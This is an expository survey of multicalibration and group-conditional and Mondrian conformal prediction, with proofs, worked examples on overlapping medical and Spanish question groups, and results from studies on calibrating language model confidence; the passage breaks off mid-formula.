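# Group-conditional and multivalid conformal prediction compared with multicalibration

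## Calibrated confidence, prediction sets and overlapping groups

Multicalibration and group-conditional conformal prediction are two families of statistical methods for making a model's stated uncertainty reliable for particular kinds of input, not only on average. Their mathematics is closely related, and both start from a trained model, labelled examples and a list of groups chosen in advance, such as medical questions or questions asked in Spanish. An input may belong to several groups. Multicalibration adjusts the model's probabilities until they match the observed frequencies within every group. Group-conditional conformal prediction gives each input a set of candidate answers, chosen so that the sets contain the true answer at a fixed rate, often 90%, within every group.

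### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match frequencies. Of all the cases to which it gives a 20% chance, about 20% should turn out positive, and likewise for every other value it uses. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, write the condition as

$$\mathbb{P}(Y=1 \mid f(X)) = f(X),$$

where $X$ is the input, $f(X)$ is the stated probability, and $Y$ equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. For a language model that answers questions, the event is usually that its answer is right, and $f(X)$ is its confidence.

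Suppose a model states 90% confidence on 200 questions and gets 150 of them right. It is overconfident by 15 points, which can be corrected by reporting 75% on such questions from then on. Roth proves in *Uncertain*, a draft textbook, that replacing each stated value with the true frequency at that value removes the calibration error and lowers the squared error of the predictions by exactly the average squared calibration error. On these 200 questions, the squared error falls by an average of 0.15², or 0.0225, per question.

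Calibration is still a weak property. A forecaster who always states the overall base rate is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about individual cases. Calibration over all inputs also doesn't guarantee calibration on any particular subset of them. If the 200 questions consist of 100 medical ones, with 60 right answers, and 100 others, with 90, then a confidence of 75% is correct overall but 15 points too high for the medical questions and 15 points too low for the others.

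Language models often fail to meet even the overall standard of calibration. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model should ideally report the probability that it is correct, given its own limitations, so that users can rely on the figure. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that models are generally overconfident on four-option questions and biased towards their own answers. In one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user and as high as 60% when it came from the model.

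Language is an obvious way to group inputs. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports calibration errors of about 21 to 34 percentage points for four older open models, averaged over the languages of a multilingual question set. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) asks models the same questions in English and 16 African languages, and its baseline fix is a separate correction for each language. This is workable when the groups don't overlap. But a medical question asked in Spanish belongs to a subject as well as a language, and a correction fitted to all Spanish questions may be wrong for the medical ones.

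### Split conformal prediction

A prediction set is the set of answers that a method keeps as plausible for one input. A larger set indicates more uncertainty. Conformal prediction builds such sets around any model, even an inaccurate one. The common version, split conformal prediction, holds some labelled examples out of training as calibration data. For a permitted error rate $\alpha$, say 10%, it works as follows.

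1. Choose a nonconformity score $s(x,y)$, a number that is low when the candidate answer $y$ fits the model's prediction for input $x$ and high when it does not. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to $y$. The choice must not depend on the calibration data.
2. Compute the score of the true answer for each of the $n$ calibration examples.
3. Sort these scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up. In other words, $\hat q$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil / n$ quantile of the calibration scores. If $k$ exceeds $n$, the threshold is infinite.
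4. For a new input, keep every answer whose score is at most $\hat q$.

With 1,000 calibration examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 901. If the 901st smallest score is 0.7, the set for a new question contains every answer to which the model assigns a probability of at least 0.3. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.55, 0.32, 0.10 and 0.03 to four options, the set contains the first two. With only eight calibration examples, $k$ would be 9, one more than the number of scores, and the method would have to include every answer.

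Conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which means that the set contains the true answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$, averaged over all inputs. The guarantee assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, so that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single population are exchangeable, but calibration questions from one year and test questions from the next may not be.

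The proof is short. Write $S_1, \dots, S_n$ for the calibration scores and $S_{n+1}$ for the score of the new question's true answer, which nobody has seen yet, and assume that no two scores tie. The set contains the true answer exactly when $S_{n+1} \le \hat q$. That happens exactly when fewer than $k$ calibration scores lie below $S_{n+1}$, or, put differently, when $S_{n+1}$ ranks $k$-th or lower in the sorted list of all $n+1$ scores. By exchangeability the new score is equally likely to occupy any of the $n+1$ ranks. Hence

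$$\mathbb{P}(\text{set contains the truth}) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1},$$

which is at least $1-\alpha$ and at most $1-\alpha + 1/(n+1)$. For $n = 1{,}000$ it is 901/1001, a hair over 90%. Ties can only raise the coverage. The argument never mentions the quality of the model, because a poor model pays in the size of its sets and not in their coverage.

This probability is an average over both the calibration data and the new question, so coverage may be somewhat lower for a particular set of calibration data. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) bounds the shortfall for independent examples. With 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, coverage has at least a 95% chance of exceeding about 86%.

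### One threshold and two overlapping groups

Averaging over inputs is more harmful. Consider 1,000 questions and two overlapping groups, medical questions (M) and questions asked in Spanish (S), which divide the questions into four disjoint cells. Suppose the score of the true answer is uniformly distributed within each cell, over a narrow range where the model is good and a wide range where it is poor. The last column of the table shows the result of using one threshold for all questions.

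| Cell | Questions | Range of the true answer's score | Coverage with one threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 400 | 0 to 0.4 | 100% |
| M only | 200 | 0 to 0.6 | 96.2% |
| S only | 200 | 0 to 0.6 | 96.2% |
| Both | 200 | 0 to 1 | 57.7% |

To find the threshold $t$ for 90% coverage overall, treat the 1,000 questions as the whole population and ignore the small correction for sample size. A threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 covers all 400 questions in the "neither" cell, a share $t/0.6$ of the 400 questions in exactly one group, and a share $t$ of the 200 in both. So

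$$400 + 400\,\frac{t}{0.6} + 200\,t = 900,$$

and $t = 15/26$, about 0.577.

The sets meet the 90% target exactly overall, but coverage in group M is 76.9%. Half of M is in the "M only" cell, where coverage is 96.2%, and half is in the "both" cell, where it is 57.7%. Coverage in group S is also 76.9%. Of the 100 questions whose sets omit the correct answer, about 85 are in the "both" cell (medical questions asked in Spanish), which holds a fifth of all questions. Coverage in the "neither" cell is above 90%, and its sets include more wrong answers than necessary, because a threshold of 0.36 would have been enough to reach 90% there.

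The marginal guarantee does not rule out much lower coverage within a group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but might be wrong for every patient under 25, provided that higher accuracy among older patients keeps the average at 95%. Vovk imagines a method with a nominal error rate of 5% that errs on 10% of men and 0% of women, and remarks that "both men and women can be unhappy" with the stated rate.

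### Why coverage at every single input is out of reach

Ideally, the prediction set would contain the true answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$ for every input $x$. This is feasible when inputs take only a few possible values, since each value appears many times in the calibration data. When inputs vary continuously, no exact input recurs, and no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, prove that for numerical answers the sets would have to be infinitely long. Vovk shows that when the answers come from a fixed list, the expected size of the set is at least $1-\alpha$ times the number of possible answers. For a four-option question at 90% coverage, that is an average of at least 3.6 options. A method could achieve the same coverage and average size by ignoring the question and returning all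 four options with probability 90% and none otherwise.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a method guaranteeing coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ at every input, for every population, gives uninformative prediction sets whenever the inputs vary continuously. Take a population with such inputs, and pick any input $x$ and any answer $y$, sensible or not. Now alter the population slightly, so that a draw yields the pair $(x, y)$ with a tiny probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise comes from the original population. In the altered population, $x$ has a positive probability and its true answer is always $y$, so the method must include $y$ in the set for $x$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. But a sample of $n$ examples contains the added pair with probability at most $n\epsilon$. Without that pair, the sample looks like one from the original population, so the method must include $y$ with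 probability at least $1-\alpha-n\epsilon$ there too. Since $\epsilon$ can be as small as one likes, the bound becomes $1-\alpha$, and it holds for every answer $y$, even when the original population is well behaved.

Text is not continuous, but the calibration data contain almost none of the new questions a language model receives, so the same difficulty arises in practice. It also affects stated probabilities. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when a model's probabilities vary continuously, no assumption-free upper bound on its calibration error can shrink to zero as data accumulate. Practitioners therefore pool nearby probabilities into bins, but the error measured from bin averages can be small even when the error within bins is large.

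Barber and colleagues also examined whether one can protect every subgroup above a certain size without naming any. One blunt method is to lower the overall error rate to $\alpha\delta$, which guarantees an error rate of at most $\alpha$ in every subgroup that makes up a fraction $\delta$ or more of the population. Even if all the errors land in one such subgroup, the rate there stays within $\alpha$. With this method, 90% coverage in any fifth of the 1,000 questions requires 98% coverage overall. The threshold rises from 0.577 to 0.9, which covers exactly 90% of the "both" cell and 100% of everything else, so the sets become very loose for four questions in five. Barber and colleagues then prove that, for numerical answers and continuous inputs, no assumption-free method can do essentially better.

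The remaining option is to restrict the subgroups to a list. Lei and Wasserman note that this works because a region of inputs with positive probability supplies repeated observations, which a single point does not. If the list is too rich for the amount of data, the impossibility returns. Inputs outside the listed groups get only whatever guarantee covers the whole population, so choosing the groups is a decision about whom to protect.

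Both supporters and critics of conformal prediction sometimes overlook guarantees for groups, which are a compromise between guarantees for individuals and guarantees on average. In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica cites a medical commentary that recommends conformal prediction as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty", which it cannot provide. She also objects to critics who dismiss the whole field because its simplest version guarantees only an average.

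### Correcting the probabilities or correcting the sets

Multicalibration uses a list of groups to correct the probabilities, so that among medical questions with a stated confidence of 75%, three quarters of the answers are right, and the same holds for Spanish questions and for every other stated confidence. Conformal methods use the list to correct the prediction sets, by letting the threshold vary with the input. The simplest way to do this is to give each cell its own threshold.

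Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, put the possible coverage goals on one scale. Exact coverage at every input is equivalent to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\,(\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\} - (1-\alpha))\big] = 0$$

for every function $f$, where $C(X)$ is the prediction set and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the set contains the truth. Demanding this only for the constant function $f = 1$ gives marginal coverage. Demanding it for the functions that equal 1 inside a listed group and 0 outside gives group-conditional coverage, whether or not the groups overlap. The same kind of condition on probabilities is called multiaccuracy: the average prediction is right in each group, without regard to which probability the model stated.

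Multicalibration is stricter than multiaccuracy because it also conditions on the predicted value, and multivalid coverage is its counterpart for prediction sets. Roth points out that a useless method, which includes every possible answer with 90% probability and none otherwise, has 90% coverage in every group. But among inputs that received the same threshold, its coverage is either 100% or zero. Multivalid coverage rules out this method by requiring the target coverage rate within each group and at each threshold value used.

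Even after a perfect correction, a confidence score and a prediction set give different information. Roth's example is a car's vision system that cannot identify the breed of a dog in the road. The prediction set may contain half a dozen breeds, and the car should brake for all of them, but a low probability for the most likely breed would not by itself show that the alternatives are also dogs.

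## Multicalibration: probabilities that are correct within every listed group

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration as a fairness condition. Its motivating example is a lender whose algorithm gives everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability matches the community's average repayment rate, the predictions are calibrated within the community, but the lender turns away the members who would have repaid. When the data contain enough information to identify those members, multicalibration treats them as a separate group and requires calibration within it too. The groups can therefore be numerous and overlapping, and can include any set that a simple rule identifies, such as a combination of four attributes, whether or not the rule mentions race or sex.

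### The definition, and how it differs from multiaccuracy

Write $\mathcal{G}$ for the list of groups. A model $f$ is perfectly multicalibrated if

$$\mathbb{P}(Y=1 \mid f(X)=v,\; X \in g) = v$$

for every group $g$ in $\mathcal{G}$ and every value $v$ that the model states. If the only group on the list is "everyone", this is ordinary calibration. Multiaccuracy drops the condition on the stated value and asks only that $\mathbb{E}[Y - f(X) \mid X \in g] = 0$ for every group.

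A multiaccurate model can still make large errors. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a group in which every member has a 50% chance of a positive outcome. A model that assigns 100% to half of them and 0% to the other half is multiaccurate because its average prediction is correct, but each prediction is off by 50 percentage points. The model is not multicalibrated, because only half of the members assigned 100% have a positive outcome.

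With finite data, any usable definition needs a tolerance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use the same tolerance $\alpha$ for every group. The definition may set aside up to a fraction $\alpha$ of a group's members, which takes care of values that the model rarely states. Among the rest, the true frequency must lie within $\alpha$ of the stated value. Their algorithm then needs a minimum group size. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, use a version that allows larger errors on rarer groups:

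$$\sum_v \mathbb{P}(f(X)=v \mid X \in g)\,\big(v - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)=v, X \in g]\big)^2 < \frac{\alpha}{\mathbb{P}(X \in g)}.$$

The left side is the group's average squared calibration error. If $\alpha$ is 0.001, a group that makes up half of all questions can have an average squared error of up to 0.002, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 4.5 percentage points. For a group that makes up 1% of questions, the limit is 0.1, a gap of about 32 points. Multiplying both sides by the group's share shows that $\alpha$ limits how much correcting any one group could lower the average squared error over all inputs. A rare group cannot contribute much to that average, however wrong its probabilities are, so anyone who cares about such a group should measure its error directly.

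### The patching algorithm and why it stops

Because the groups overlap, the standard algorithm does not correct each one separately but makes one small correction at a time.

1. Round every stated probability to a grid, such as multiples of 0.01, so that each value recurs in the data.
2. For every group and every stated value, take the region of inputs that are in the group and have that value. Compute its mass $m$, meaning its share of all inputs, and the gap $d$, meaning the observed frequency minus the stated value.
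3. Choose the region with the largest $m d^2$ and add $d$ to every prediction in it. This is a patch.
4. Round again, and repeat from step 2 until every group is within the tolerance.

The final predictor is the original model plus an ordered list of patches. For a new input, the system goes through the list and applies each patch if the input is in that patch's group and the current prediction has the value that the patch corrects. The system must therefore be able to tell which groups an input belongs to without knowing the right answer.

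It isn't obvious that this process ends, since each patch can undo part of an earlier one. The proof that it does tracks the squared error. Before a patch, every prediction in the region equals $v$, and the average outcome there is $v+d$. The patch replaces $v$ by $v+d$ and leaves everything outside the region alone, so the squared error over all inputs falls by

$$m\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-v)^2 - (Y-v-d)^2 \mid \text{region}\big] = m\big(2d\,\mathbb{E}[Y-v \mid \text{region}] - d^2\big) = m\,(2d^2-d^2) = m\,d^2.$$

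Roth proves this identity for a shift of all predictions at once, where $m=1$. The squared error of a probability is always between 0 and 1, so if every patch lowers it by at least a fixed amount $\epsilon$, there can be at most $1/\epsilon$ patches.

Such an $\epsilon$ exists. While a group violates the tolerance, the values of $m d^2$ for its regions sum to more than $\alpha$. If the grid has about $1/\alpha$ values, at least one region must contribute about $\alpha^2$ or more. The number of patches is therefore at most a constant times $1/\alpha^2$, and Detommaso and colleagues give a bound of $4/\alpha^2$ after accounting for rounding. The bound does not depend on the number of groups, although a longer list makes each search slower. The same reasoning works for quantiles, with pinball loss in place of squared error.

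The proof also shows that multicalibration, unlike most fairness conditions, does not conflict with accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that for any starting model there is a multicalibrated one whose squared error is at most $6\alpha$ higher, and that if the correction changes the predictions a lot, it makes them more accurate.

Multicalibration needs more labelled data than multiaccuracy. In their analysis, the number of examples needed is proportional to $1/(\alpha^2\gamma)$ for multiaccuracy and $1/(\alpha^{5.5}\gamma^{1.5})$ for multicalibration, where $\alpha$ is the tolerance and $\gamma$ is the share of the smallest group. Both also grow with the logarithm of the number of groups. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points and a smallest group of 10%, and leaving out constants and logarithms, that is 1,000 examples for multiaccuracy and 10 million for multicalibration. These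 numbers are sufficient in the worst case, and practical needs may be far lower. Part of the gap arises because the regions that multicalibration checks are smaller than the groups. Another part arises because multiaccuracy checks groups fixed in advance, while multicalibration's regions depend on earlier patches, and therefore on the same data the algorithm uses to check them.

### The four cells again

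We reuse the 1,000 questions from the previous section, with the groups M (medical) and S (Spanish), and add "everyone" to the list as a third group. Suppose the model states a confidence of 0.8 on every question. Its accuracy is 0.9 on the 400 questions in neither M nor S, 0.8 on the 200 in M only, 0.8 on the 200 in S only, and 0.6 on the 200 in both. It gets 800 of the 1,000 right, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated overall. But it gets only 280 of the 400 questions in M right, or 70%, and the same is true in S.

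The table shows the steps of the algorithm when it applies the most valuable patch each time, ignoring rounding. M and S tie for the first patch, and starting with S would give the same table with M and S swapped.

| Patch | Questions it changes | Confidence | Fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| M at 0.8 | 400 (M only, both) | 0.8 to 0.7 | 0.0040 |
| Everyone at 0.8 | 600 (neither, S only) | 0.8 to 0.867 | 0.0027 |
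| S at 0.7 | 200 (both) | 0.7 to 0.6 | 0.0020 |
| M at 0.7 | 200 (M only) | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.0020 |
| S at 0.867 | 200 (S only) | 0.867 to 0.8 | 0.0009 |
| Everyone at 0.867 | 400 (neither) | 0.867 to 0.9 | 0.0004 |

After six patches, the confidence in every cell equals the accuracy there, and the squared error has fallen from 0.160 to 0.148. Each patch lowers the squared error, although the first moves the confidence on "M only" questions away from its correct value of 0.8 and the fourth moves it back. With a tolerance of $\alpha = 0.003$, the algorithm would stop after the first patch, because patching any one group would then lower the squared error by at most 0.0027. Medical questions in Spanish would keep a confidence of 0.7, although their accuracy is 0.6.

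Multiaccuracy is easier to reach than multicalibration. Detommaso and colleagues describe a one-step method that adds a constant for each group an input belongs to and chooses the constants by regression. Here it raises every confidence to 0.914, then subtracts 0.143 for membership in M and another 0.143 for membership in S. The confidence becomes 0.914 for questions in neither group, 0.771 for those in exactly one, and 0.629 for those in both. Average confidence now exactly matches accuracy over all questions, over M and over S, but medical questions with a stated confidence of 0.771 have an accuracy of 0.8. The remaining errors are at most 3 percentage points, and this step achieves 95% of the possible reduction in squared error.

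Multicalibration may not correct a cell that isn't on the list, so any cell that matters has to be listed. Suppose accuracy were 0.9 on questions in neither group, 0.6 in M only, 0.6 in S only and 1.0 in both. A constant confidence of 0.8 would then match the average accuracy overall, in M and in S, so the algorithm would change nothing. Confidence on medical questions in Spanish would stay 20 points too low.

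### When correction is worth it

The squared-error argument holds exactly on the data the algorithm uses, but patches can make predictions worse on new data. In a region with 20 questions and a true accuracy of 80%, the observed accuracy typically differs from the true accuracy by 9 points through chance alone, and a patch would copy that noise into the model. Longer lists of groups and finer grids create more of these small regions.

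Researchers have disagreed about whether the gains outweigh this risk. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) compared three approaches: ordinary training alone; ordinary training followed by a standard recalibration, which fits one adjustment for all inputs (Platt scaling, isotonic regression or temperature scaling); and ordinary training followed by a multicalibration algorithm. They gave each approach the same limited amount of data to divide between training and correction, and judged it by the calibration error in its worst-calibrated group. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two language and two image datasets, with models ranging from decision trees to language models of 90 million parameters.

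Models that were calibrated overall after ordinary training were generally also fairly well calibrated within groups. For simple neural networks on the tabular datasets, multicalibration did not improve calibration in the worst group. It did help models that started out badly calibrated, as well as large vision and language models, but it was very sensitive to its settings and could require a wide search to avoid overfitting. Standard recalibration sometimes did nearly as well, with far less computation and no settings to tune.

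Hansen and colleagues also point out that almost any imperfect model is miscalibrated on some groups, such as the set of all inputs it gets wrong. A finding that a model needs no correction therefore applies only to the listed groups, which in their study were defined by attributes that a practitioner might consider sensitive.

The case for correction rests largely on *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method in use at Meta. Engineers there struggled to say which groups they wanted to protect, so the method needs only a set of features, such as age and country. It trains a series of small decision trees to predict the current model's errors from those features and the model's own prediction. A branch such as "under 25, in Brazil, stated probability above 0.7" corresponds to a region in the patching algorithm. Since a correction can create new errors, the method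 runs for several rounds, each starting from the previous round's output. It stops when the loss on held-out data gets worse, and leaves the original model unchanged if the first round does not help.

On 11 tabular datasets, with logistic regression as the starting model, MCGrad lowered the worst-group error by an average of 56% across a large, automatically generated collection of groups. Isotonic regression lowered it by 10%. The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues lowered it by only 1% and increased it on four datasets. The gap was smaller on a short list of groups named in advance, where MCGrad lowered the error by 54%, a rival tree-based method by 51%, and the Hébert-Johnson algorithm by 36%. MCGrad did this without receiving the list, which the other two methods were given.

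Meta ran live production tests on 27 models that already used Platt scaling, and the version with MCGrad did significantly better on 24. On a second platform, Tax and colleagues compared 120 models with and without MCGrad. Log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, improved for 88.7% of them, and overall calibration error improved for 86%. In a later round with 65 models, log loss improved for 80.3%, but calibration error rose by at least 26% for the worst tenth of models. The team examined a sample of the bad cases and attributed most of them to engineers' mistakes, such as drawing training and test data from different populations.

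These figures are good evidence that the method is safe and useful at scale, but they provide little information about groups, because the production metrics are all averages over all inputs. Also, the baseline models on the second platform were uncorrected, so standard recalibration might have produced part of the gain.

Tax and colleagues say that their results contradict those of Hansen and colleagues on how well isotonic regression performs and on the trade-off between multicalibration and predictive performance. Some of this disagreement probably comes from the starting models. Logistic regression cannot represent many of the feature interactions that trees can capture, so it leaves more to correct than a neural network does. Both groups report that the original patching algorithm is hard to use without safeguards. A single overall recalibration takes little compute, so it remains a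 sensible baseline for any multicalibration method.

### Confidence in language model answers

Applying multicalibration to language models is difficult because it requires an initial confidence and groups, and a question does not come with columns such as age or country that could define the groups. Detommaso and colleagues get the initial confidence by asking the model whether its own answer is true or false and comparing the probabilities it gives to the two words. They form groups either by clustering the questions by meaning, using numerical representations of the text, or by having the model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics or needs at least high-school knowledge.

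They tested four open models of that time, including Mistral-7B, on six question-answering datasets. The basic patching algorithm overfitted. On all six datasets, it had a higher squared error on new questions than histogram binning, which applies the same correction to every question with a given stated value, regardless of group. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the patching algorithm's error was 0.305, compared with 0.204 for histogram binning.

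As remedies, the paper proposes patching larger regions, made up of all predictions above or below a value instead of only those equal to it, and adjusting the predictions along a curve instead of by a constant. It also proposes stopping the algorithm when the error on held-out data no longer falls or the next region is too small. With these changes, squared error on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell from 0.305 before any correction to 0.225, compared with 0.252 for basic patching and 0.230 for histogram binning.

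The groups account for less of this improvement than the headline comparison suggests. A logistic version of the one-step multiaccuracy method came within 0.004 of the improved patching on every dataset, much as it nearly matched full multicalibration in the four-cell example. A single adjustment curve for all questions also did well. On medical questions in MMLU, it cut the average squared calibration error from 0.062 to 0.0070, while the improved patching cut it to 0.0064. The patching had the lower error in all 16 subject areas, but often by a small margin. The clearest exception was security, where the patching had an error of 0.024 and the single curve 0.038. Most of the models' miscalibration was evidently shared across subjects, so one overall correction removed most of it.

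Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) observe in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* that grouping questions by subject can hide errors that cancel out. Using topics as groups, they corrected the confidence of Qwen3-8B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Among computer security questions with a corrected confidence between 70% and 80%, the average confidence (76.1%) was close to the accuracy (74.7%). But accuracy was only 50.0% when the written reasoning included more than one serious candidate answer, and 90.6% otherwise.

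They therefore add groups based on the reasoning. A second model reads each reasoning trace and answers ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, admits to guessing, or corrects an earlier claim. The reasoning only has to differ, on average, between right and wrong answers, so it doesn't have to be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

The experiment covers MMLU, a harder version of it (MMLU-Pro), and two sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. Each benchmark has between 27 and 42 overlapping topic groups, which come from clusters of similar questions. The initial confidence is the true-or-false score that Detommaso and colleagues used. The table gives the squared error on held-out questions for the uncorrected score, for histogram binning without groups, and for patching with three different lists.

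| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Binning, no groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topic and reasoning groups | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Again, correcting the overall level gives the largest gain. Topic groups reduce the squared error by a further 7% to 23%, and reasoning groups reduce what remains by another 4.5% to 15%. This last gain comes more from added information than from better calibration within topics. On MMLU, the average calibration error within topics was 0.008 with topic groups alone and 0.010 with both lists. The reasoning groups lower the squared error because they help separate right answers from wrong ones, which allows the stated probabilities to spread out.

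Adding topic groups helps the worst-calibrated topic most. On PopQA, that topic's average squared calibration error was 0.436 after binning without groups and 0.090 with topic groups, which correspond to typical gaps of 66 and 30 points between confidence and accuracy. Some of the remaining error is probably noise, since the smallest topics may have only about 40 held-out questions spread over ten confidence bins. Even so, users still can't take the confidence scores at face value on every topic. Multicalibration permits an error this large because the topic is rare.

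Adding groups can make the result worse. Fedorova and colleagues prove that a new group can help only if it reveals errors that the existing groups miss, and they show with a three-input example that revealing such errors does not guarantee an improvement. In the example, adding the group "everyone" leads the algorithm to a patch that gives all three inputs the same confidence. The remaining errors are within the tolerance, so the algorithm stops with a worse result than it would have reached without that group. In a separate test on detecting unsafe responses, adding reasoning groups with five extra questions about safety lowered the squared error from 0.107 to 0.102 but raised the error of the worst topic from 0.068 to 0.106.

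All these corrections assume that new questions resemble the calibration data. Fedorova and colleagues tested this assumption by fitting corrections on one benchmark and evaluating them on another. Qwen3-8B answers 83% of MMLU questions correctly but only 21% of PopQA questions, so a correction learned on PopQA makes the model's probabilities far too low on MMLU. With topic groups, the squared error on MMLU rose from 0.233 without correction to 0.432. Used alone, reasoning groups did better than topic groups in all 12 pairings of benchmarks, presumably because an expression of doubt means much the same on any benchmark. But when fitted on PopQA and evaluated on MMLU, even they gave a squared error of 0.240, slightly worse than no correction.

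## Mondrian conformal prediction: a separate threshold for each disjoint group

Multicalibration makes many small corrections because its groups overlap, and correcting one group can disturb another. Disjoint groups don't have this problem, so a much simpler method works for prediction sets. Mondrian conformal prediction, which Vovk and co-authors introduced in 2003, divides the cases into cells and runs split conformal prediction separately in each. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) traces the name to Piet Mondrian's paintings, which divide the canvas into non-overlapping rectangles.

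### One threshold per cell

Suppose $n_c$ of the calibration examples fall in cell $c$. The cell's threshold $\hat q_c$ comes from the split conformal formula with $n_c$ in place of $n$, so it is the $k_c$-th smallest of their scores, where $k_c = \lceil (n_c+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. A new input gets the threshold of its cell. The method guarantees

$$\mathbb{P}(Y \in C(X) \mid X \in c) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every cell } c.$$

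The proof reuses the earlier rank argument. Swapping two cases in the same cell doesn't change which cell any case belongs to. So if all the cases are exchangeable, those within a cell are exchangeable too, and the new score is equally likely to take any of the $n_c+1$ ranks in its cell.

*Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023) points out that the cases only need to be exchangeable within each cell, and that each cell may use its own nonconformity score. The guarantee therefore still holds if the mix of cells changes after calibration.

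In the example with 1,000 questions, the cell thresholds are 0.36 for questions in neither group, 0.54 for M only, 0.54 for S only, and 0.9 for medical questions in Spanish. Coverage is 90% in every cell, and therefore in M, in S and overall. If the number of medical questions in Spanish doubled, coverage would still be 90%, whereas with the single threshold of 0.577 overall coverage would fall from 90% to 84.6%.

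Separate thresholds mostly redistribute interval width, making intervals wider in groups where the model is less certain and narrower where it is more certain. *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction* (2026) compares Mondrian with ordinary split conformal prediction on five regression datasets, using quartiles of the model's prediction as groups. On California house prices, the ordinary method gave every case an interval of width 1.537. Mondrian intervals ranged from 0.832 in the lowest quartile to 2.180 in the highest, with an average of 1.470. On a materials database, Mondrian intervals were 18% to 30% narrower in three quartiles but 105% wider in the remaining one, and 8% wider on average.

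### Cells that depend on the answer

A cell may also depend on the true answer. The system doesn't know that answer for a new case, so it compares each candidate with the threshold of the cell that the case would belong to if the candidate were true:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : s(x,y) \le \hat q_{c(x,y)}\,\}.$$

For the true answer, this comparison uses the correct cell, so the rank argument still holds.

The most common version gives each label its own threshold. Vovk calls the resulting property label-conditional validity and values it because it controls the counterparts of false positive and false negative rates. Suppose a filter labels messages "safe" or "unsafe", and 10% of messages are unsafe. A filter that always returns the set {safe} has 90% marginal coverage but misses every unsafe message. With separate thresholds, the sets include "unsafe" for at least 90% of unsafe messages and "safe"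 for at least 90% of safe ones. If the classifier is poor, many sets will contain both labels.

Multicalibration has no direct equivalent of label-conditional coverage, because its groups have to depend on the input alone. In a group made up only of messages that really are unsafe, the frequency of "unsafe" would be 100% by definition, so any stated probability below 1 would count as miscalibrated. However, label-conditional coverage doesn't give the kind of figure that a calibrated probability provides, such as how often a message with the set {safe} is in fact unsafe.

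### When a cell is too small

*pintervals* (2026), a paper on a software package for prediction intervals, identifies the number of calibration points in each group as the limiting factor. At 90% coverage, a group with fewer than nine calibration points has an infinite threshold, so its prediction sets include every possible answer. If the groups are defined by label, every prediction set includes any label with fewer than nine calibration points.

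Nine examples are enough for a finite threshold, which is the largest of the nine scores, but that threshold is unreliable. Actual coverage falls below 80% if all nine scores come from the lowest 80% of the score distribution, which has a probability of $0.8^9$, or about 13%. The guarantee still holds because it applies to average coverage over possible calibration samples.

Small cells can also give sets that are too large. When no scores tie, average coverage is $k_c/(n_c+1)$. It rises from 90% with nine examples to 94.7% with 18, because the threshold is still the largest score in the cell, and returns to 90% with 19.

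Crossing attributes soon produces cells this small. Ten yes-or-no attributes make $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ cells. Even if the calibration examples were spread evenly across the cells, the method would need 9,216 of them to give every cell a finite threshold.

A cleverer rule for setting thresholds might seem to offer a way out. Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, prove a limit on such rules, which they call a support barrier. Their setting is more general than coverage. Conformal risk control replaces the question of whether the set misses the truth with a loss between 0 and $B$ that never increases when the set grows. If the answers are grades of disease from 0 to 4, for instance, the loss could be the distance from the true grade to the nearest grade in the set, with a loss of 4 for an empty set. To keep the average loss in a group $g$ at or below $\alpha$,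 the method picks the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(t) + B}{n_g+1} \le \alpha,$$

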